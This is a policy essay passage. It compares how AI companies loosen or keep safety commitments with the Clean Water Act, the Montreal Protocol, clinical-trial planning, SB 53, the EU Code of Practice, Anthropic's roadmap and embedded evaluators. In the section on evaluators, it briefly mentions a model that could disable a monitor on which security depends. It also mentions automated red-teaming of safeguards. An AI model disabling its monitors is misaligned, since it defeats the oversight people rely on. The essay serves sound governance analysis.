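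The Act also stops a factory from polluting more because a neighbour has polluted less. When a regulator reallocates a river's pollution allowance because of new information, it can loosen one permit holder's limit only if the total discharge falls and the new shares don't result from another polluter cutting its discharge to comply with the law. An AI company that relaxed its filters because its rivals had improved theirs would be doing the equivalent of what this provision forbids.

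A more surprising exception covers permit holders who can't meet their limit, even though their difficulties don't make their waste less harmful. If a company has installed the required treatment equipment and run it properly but still failed, the regulator may set the new limit at the level the company actually achieved. The Act restricts how far this or any other exception can weaken a permit. The new limit can't be looser than the current national guidelines for the industry, and it can't cause the river to violate its water quality standard.

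In *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules* (around 1989), James Elder, an official at the Environmental Protection Agency, uses two examples to show how the floor works. In the first, a factory has a limit of 1,000 milligrams of suspended solids per litre. It has installed the right equipment but still discharges 6,000, which the national guidelines would permit. The regulator must refuse to loosen the limit, because the river already fails its standard and will keep failing unless the factory meets the existing limit. In the second, a sewage works already meets its ammonia limit on a clean river, and new flow data show that the river could take more ammonia. Elder says the regulator could "possibly" loosen that limit, depending on the state's policy for protecting clean water.

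The floor works because somebody has written down how clean the river must be, separately from what each factory may discharge. Most AI companies have not written down what level of safety they mean to protect, so they would have to do so before they could copy the rule.

The rule is good at preventing gradual weakening through individual permits, and outsiders can ask a court to enforce it. Rio Hondo Land & Cattle challenged a 2017 permit in New Mexico, and a federal appeals court found in *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA* that the agency had used an exception properly. But the rule doesn't stop a state from changing the standard itself. Elder notes that a state may reclassify what a stretch of water is for if it follows the required procedure, and a dirtier river may then comply.

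People are also reluctant to accept a limit that is hard to loosen. *Antibacksliding*, a legal article on the rule, warns permit holders to check carefully what they agree to, since regulators press them to accept limits that may be impossible to meet. A factory must have a permit, but an AI company can avoid making voluntary promises it can't later loosen by promising very little. And if a limit was wrong from the start for reasons that everyone could have known, the new-information exception won't help, and the permit holder may remain bound by it.

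### Adjusting a treaty

An anti-backsliding rule doesn't fix a limit that turns out to be too lax. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, handles that problem better. Its first version required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Scientists soon found that this cut would not be enough.

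An amendment binds only the governments that ratify it, and ratification can take years. The treaty's drafters therefore reserved amendments for larger changes, such as adding new chemicals, and created a quicker procedure, called an adjustment, for changing the timetable for chemicals already on the list. Expert panels assess the science at least every four years. A government that wants an adjustment has to circulate its proposal six months before the countries meet. They try to agree unanimously, but if they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The adjustment then binds every country in the treaty, including those that voted against it, about six months after the official notice.

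In 1990 the countries used this procedure to replace the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. They tightened the treaty's requirements twice in five years without changing its purpose.

The procedure also prevents a country from loosening its own timetable, whereas under the Seoul commitments each AI company could apparently raise its own threshold as long as it published its reasons. Governments still got relief through exemptions. Developed countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, in 2005, except for "critical" uses. For that year the United States obtained exemptions covering more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The exemptions later shrank, but for several years they made the timetable less strict than it looked.

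If a limit is too strict, the countries can presumably correct it by the same vote, so a mistake need not last long. But a country with a good case has to persuade most of the others. AI companies would face the same difficulty if they adopted a similar procedure, and the companies with the least to lose from a strict limit might vote to keep it on a rival.

### Deciding before the results

Medical researchers sometimes change a trial while it is running. They may drop a dose that isn't working, recruit more patients or stop early because the drug is plainly effective. Drug regulators accept such adaptive trials but expect researchers to plan the possible changes before seeing the results.

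The reason is partly mathematical. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance that a useless drug will produce a statistically significant result by luck. If they test the data five times, after each fifth of the patients, and stop at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14 percent. But if they plan the five tests beforehand, they can set a stricter threshold of about 1.6 percent for each one, which keeps the overall chance at 5 percent and still lets them stop at any of the five.

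An AI company can make the same mistake as the researchers who didn't plan. Suppose a test has a 20 percent chance of passing a dangerous model. If the company runs five independent versions of the test and accepts a pass on any one of them, that chance rises to about 67 percent. The company could prevent this by deciding in advance how many versions to run and how to combine the results.

In many clinical trials, an independent committee sees the results as they come in but the sponsor does not, so the sponsor can't redesign the trial to suit the data. At AI companies, by contrast, the people who first see a model's test results usually also interpret the threshold.

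Planning ahead doesn't help if the plan was too lenient, or if nobody thought to measure the worst side effect. It also makes mistakes harder to correct. If researchers discover halfway through that they chose a poor measure of success, they can change it, but regulators will trust the result less and may want another trial, which could take years. But the committee can recommend stopping a trial for safety at any time. An AI company could similarly allow unplanned changes that tighten a rule but require a fresh study before loosening one.

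### Legal duties to publish and explain

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to follow the safety framework they publish and to review it at least once a year. This applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

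| | When the developer discloses a change | What it explains | Who can block the change beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | To the public, within 30 days of a material change | Its justification | Nobody outside the company |
| EU Code of Practice | To the EU's AI Office, within five business days of confirming it | How and why the framework changed | Nobody outside the company |
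| Anthropic's July 2026 policy | To the public, by the day it takes effect | The differences from the last version | Anthropic's board |

Under SB 53, a developer can't follow a weaker rule than the one it has published, and it can't make a material change without justifying it. But the law sets no standard for the justification. A developer could meet this duty by writing that its competitors had weaker safeguards and that it had decided to match them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of revenue for a company large enough to fall under these rules. The benefit of these loose requirements is that a developer can correct a real mistake the same day it finds it.

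The EU's approach is somewhat stronger because a regulator sees the unredacted framework. Companies that sign the code also promise to keep their frameworks up to the state of the art and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The AI Office can therefore object that a revised framework no longer meets the code, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act. These powers could stop a company from openly weakening its framework, which SB 53 can't do, but only if the regulator is willing to disagree with the company about what is acceptable. A company might also keep a useless safeguard to avoid arguing with the regulator about removing it.

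Anthropic still leaves revisions of its policy to its board, which must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but doesn't need its approval. The trust must approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports, but it can't stop the board from removing the requirement for outside review. The 2025 version of the policy required Anthropic to publish a change before it took effect. The current version allows publication on the same day, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand.

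Change logs are useful but can leave things out. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to release a model needing its third level of safeguards until it had defined the fourth. It released one in May 2025 without having done so. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the main version history did not explicitly mention dropping the promise. The log in the current policy does mention it, in the March 2025 entry, where Anthropic explains that the promise would have added "unnecessary complexity". A reader who relied on the version history Obsolete saw might have thought the promise was still in force.

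Anthropic also pays an outside reviewer to check, about once a year, whether it has followed its main procedures. The review is deliberately limited to procedure, so the company would pass even if its board had properly approved a change that doubled the risk.

### What happened to the roadmap goals

Since February 2026 Anthropic has kept many of its plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says in the July policy that it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

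Anthropic keeps the old wording of goals it has finished or changed, so anyone can check how it has done. Its *Previous goals* (2026) covers five of them.

| Goal | First target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Find ways around its own safeguards better than paid outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Study how long to keep customers' data, then set a new goal or announce that it won't | 1 April 2026 for the study | Finished the study in March and set no new goal |
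| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Chose two, then moved one deadline from May to September |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Declared the goal met on 8 July |
| Check systematically that its models follow their constitution, its statement of how they should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired the goal on 19 October, partly unmet |

Anthropic did well on its first goal. In the autumn it compared an automated system with the outsiders' best attempts on eight questions across three generations of filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equally well in the other, and it took a day or two, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, but by criteria it had stated in February, before it knew the outcome.

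The delayed security project involved a small-scale trial of running the company under extreme security, including networks cut off from the internet. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the first phase by four and a half months to free staff for other security work that it thought would do more good. Because the reason for the delay was safety, it seems consistent with the company's aim. Anthropic also doubted at the time that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon. If it had dropped the project because of its doubts, it might not have learned that isolation was more feasible than it expected. It left out the physical security measures it had originally included, but still considered the goal broadly achieved.

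The alignment goal is the hardest to reconcile with the aim. Anthropic met some parts of the goal, such as keeping the public constitution up to date. It stopped one check on training data because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. That result is evidence that the check was unnecessary, but it could also mean the check was poor at finding problems. Anthropic could have tested this by planting bad examples in the data, but its update doesn't mention doing so.

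Anthropic had also promised to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly by trying to defeat them, but it admits that it did this "not as extensively as we had intended". It gave no evidence that less testing was enough, and it retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals work best. Its current roadmap has five dated goals, none on alignment (Anthropic, 2026). The company was candid about the shortfall and may well replace the goal with a better one. But for now it has lowered its stated ambition where it fell short, and its explanation doesn't show that it had a better reason than the failure.

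The Clean Water Act's exception for companies that try and fail would have been a useful model here. Anthropic could have shown that it had made a serious effort, published how much testing it had managed, and treated that amount as the minimum from then on.

The retirement may also have weakened the policy. The July policy lists systematic alignment assessments among the measures for Anthropic's research threshold, and three weeks later the company announced that it had met that threshold. But a footnote describes the list as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, not as separate plans. If Anthropic had made its commitment to these assessments in the roadmap, it isn't clear how much of that commitment remains. The board must approve changes to the policy, but the policy doesn't require anyone in particular to approve changes to the roadmap.

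The archive makes it hard for Anthropic to abandon a goal without anyone noticing, but the company can still easily replace a mistaken goal and explain why. The archive doesn't stop Anthropic from abandoning a goal openly. Anthropic also provides the accounts of what happened, a limitation that Williams and Freund pointed out when the roadmap was new.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can check what it reports. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to the company's *An update on independent evaluators*, it can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information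 and ask for delays. Amodei says a White House accord has recommended similar arrangements for the whole industry.

Embedded evaluators are well placed to catch a company that breaks its own rules or cites only the studies that reassured it. For example, they saw the private figures behind Anthropic's August risk report and could point out that the public version understated them. They can also help a company loosen a rule when it should. If the company itself says a threshold is too strict, people will suspect its motives, but they have more reason to believe an evaluator who has seen all the evidence and gains nothing from the change.

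Redaction limits how much reviewers can tell anyone else. The July policy partly addresses this for reviews of risk reports by requiring reviewers to say whether the redactions hide anything material to their disagreements with the company. Readers then know whether something important is missing, though not what it is.

The scope of a review can also be too narrow. Since July, Anthropic has been able to give different parts of a risk report to different reviewers. One reviewer might find that a model could disable a monitor, while another accepts the company's security because of that same monitor. Each could be right about the part they read, but neither would see that the security depends on a monitor the model could disable. In the same revision, Anthropic replaced its promise to show the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance with a promise to show it to at least 200.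 It gave sensible reasons, including the company's growth, but fewer people can now notice when the public version is misleading.

Evaluators' dependence on the companies they review is harder to fix. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company and those whose success depends "entirely" on companies like it. But few organisations have the necessary expertise, and METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiner to leave. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including who would pay them and how they would stay independent.

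Even an independent evaluator can't stop a board that reads a damning review and decides to go ahead, because the evaluator can only report. An outside judge with the power to decide would do more to keep the commitment from weakening, but the company would also be bound by that judge's mistakes.

### Shared limits that can loosen

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Amodei each proposed limits for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. The proposal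 also draws a firm line, with OpenAI stating that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control.

Keeping the purpose fixed while letting the limits change is sensible. The trouble is that the limits change with the company's confidence, which can grow because the company has better evidence or, as with NASA's managers, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Altman's wording earlier in the year was better. Developments Today's *OpenAI frames AGI as a political and economic question* reports that he wrote of relaxing constraints only when more evidence supports it.

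Tying the limit to human ability creates another problem, because AI tools can raise that ability. Suppose AI is allowed to be at most twice as capable as people at some task, and AI tools make people 50 percent better at it. If the companies compare AI with people who use those tools, the limit also rises by 50 percent, although nobody has made AI any safer. They would have to compare AI with people working without it, or each generation of AI would help raise the limit for the next.

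OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the model predicts the next word as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. This number is harder to reinterpret than a phrase like "dramatic acceleration", provided every company tests its models on the same text in the same way. But it can only show when extra scrutiny should begin. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it, and that an agreement would also have to name who reviews that evidence and who can require a pause.

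Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is fair about the current text, which no company could yet violate, but too harsh on the idea, since a speed limit that a council may change is still a limit. If the companies agreed on numerical limits and could change them only by a vote, as governments do under the Montreal Protocol, no company could loosen the limits for itself, and each would have to accept the result even when it lost the vote.

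Amodei wants legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, but his essay also makes a firm commitment: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can't easily hold Anthropic to that, because it depends on what the company believes.

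The proposed speed limit would be easier to enforce. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, instead of the 14 days Anthropic now waits. Suppose each new model takes 120 days to build with help from the previous one, and all work stops during the wait. A 14-day wait would then lengthen the cycle by about 12 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models.

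A fixed wait prevents a company under pressure from talking itself into an exception. But a developer could let the 90 days pass without learning anything, and the model would be no safer. If automated research turned out to be harmless, the law would also delay useful work until legislators changed it. They could reduce that delay by setting a minimum wait in the law and letting a regulator adjust any time beyond it as evidence came in.

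Some critics object to the source of these ideas. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A law would partly answer this objection, since legislators would write it and courts could enforce it, though a company can also shape a law to suit itself.

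A new law can weaken protection by replacing an older one. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) thought a bill Anthropic had drafted earlier in the autumn was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Congress could guard against this with a floor like the Clean Water Act's, letting a federal rule replace a state rule only if it is at least as strict.
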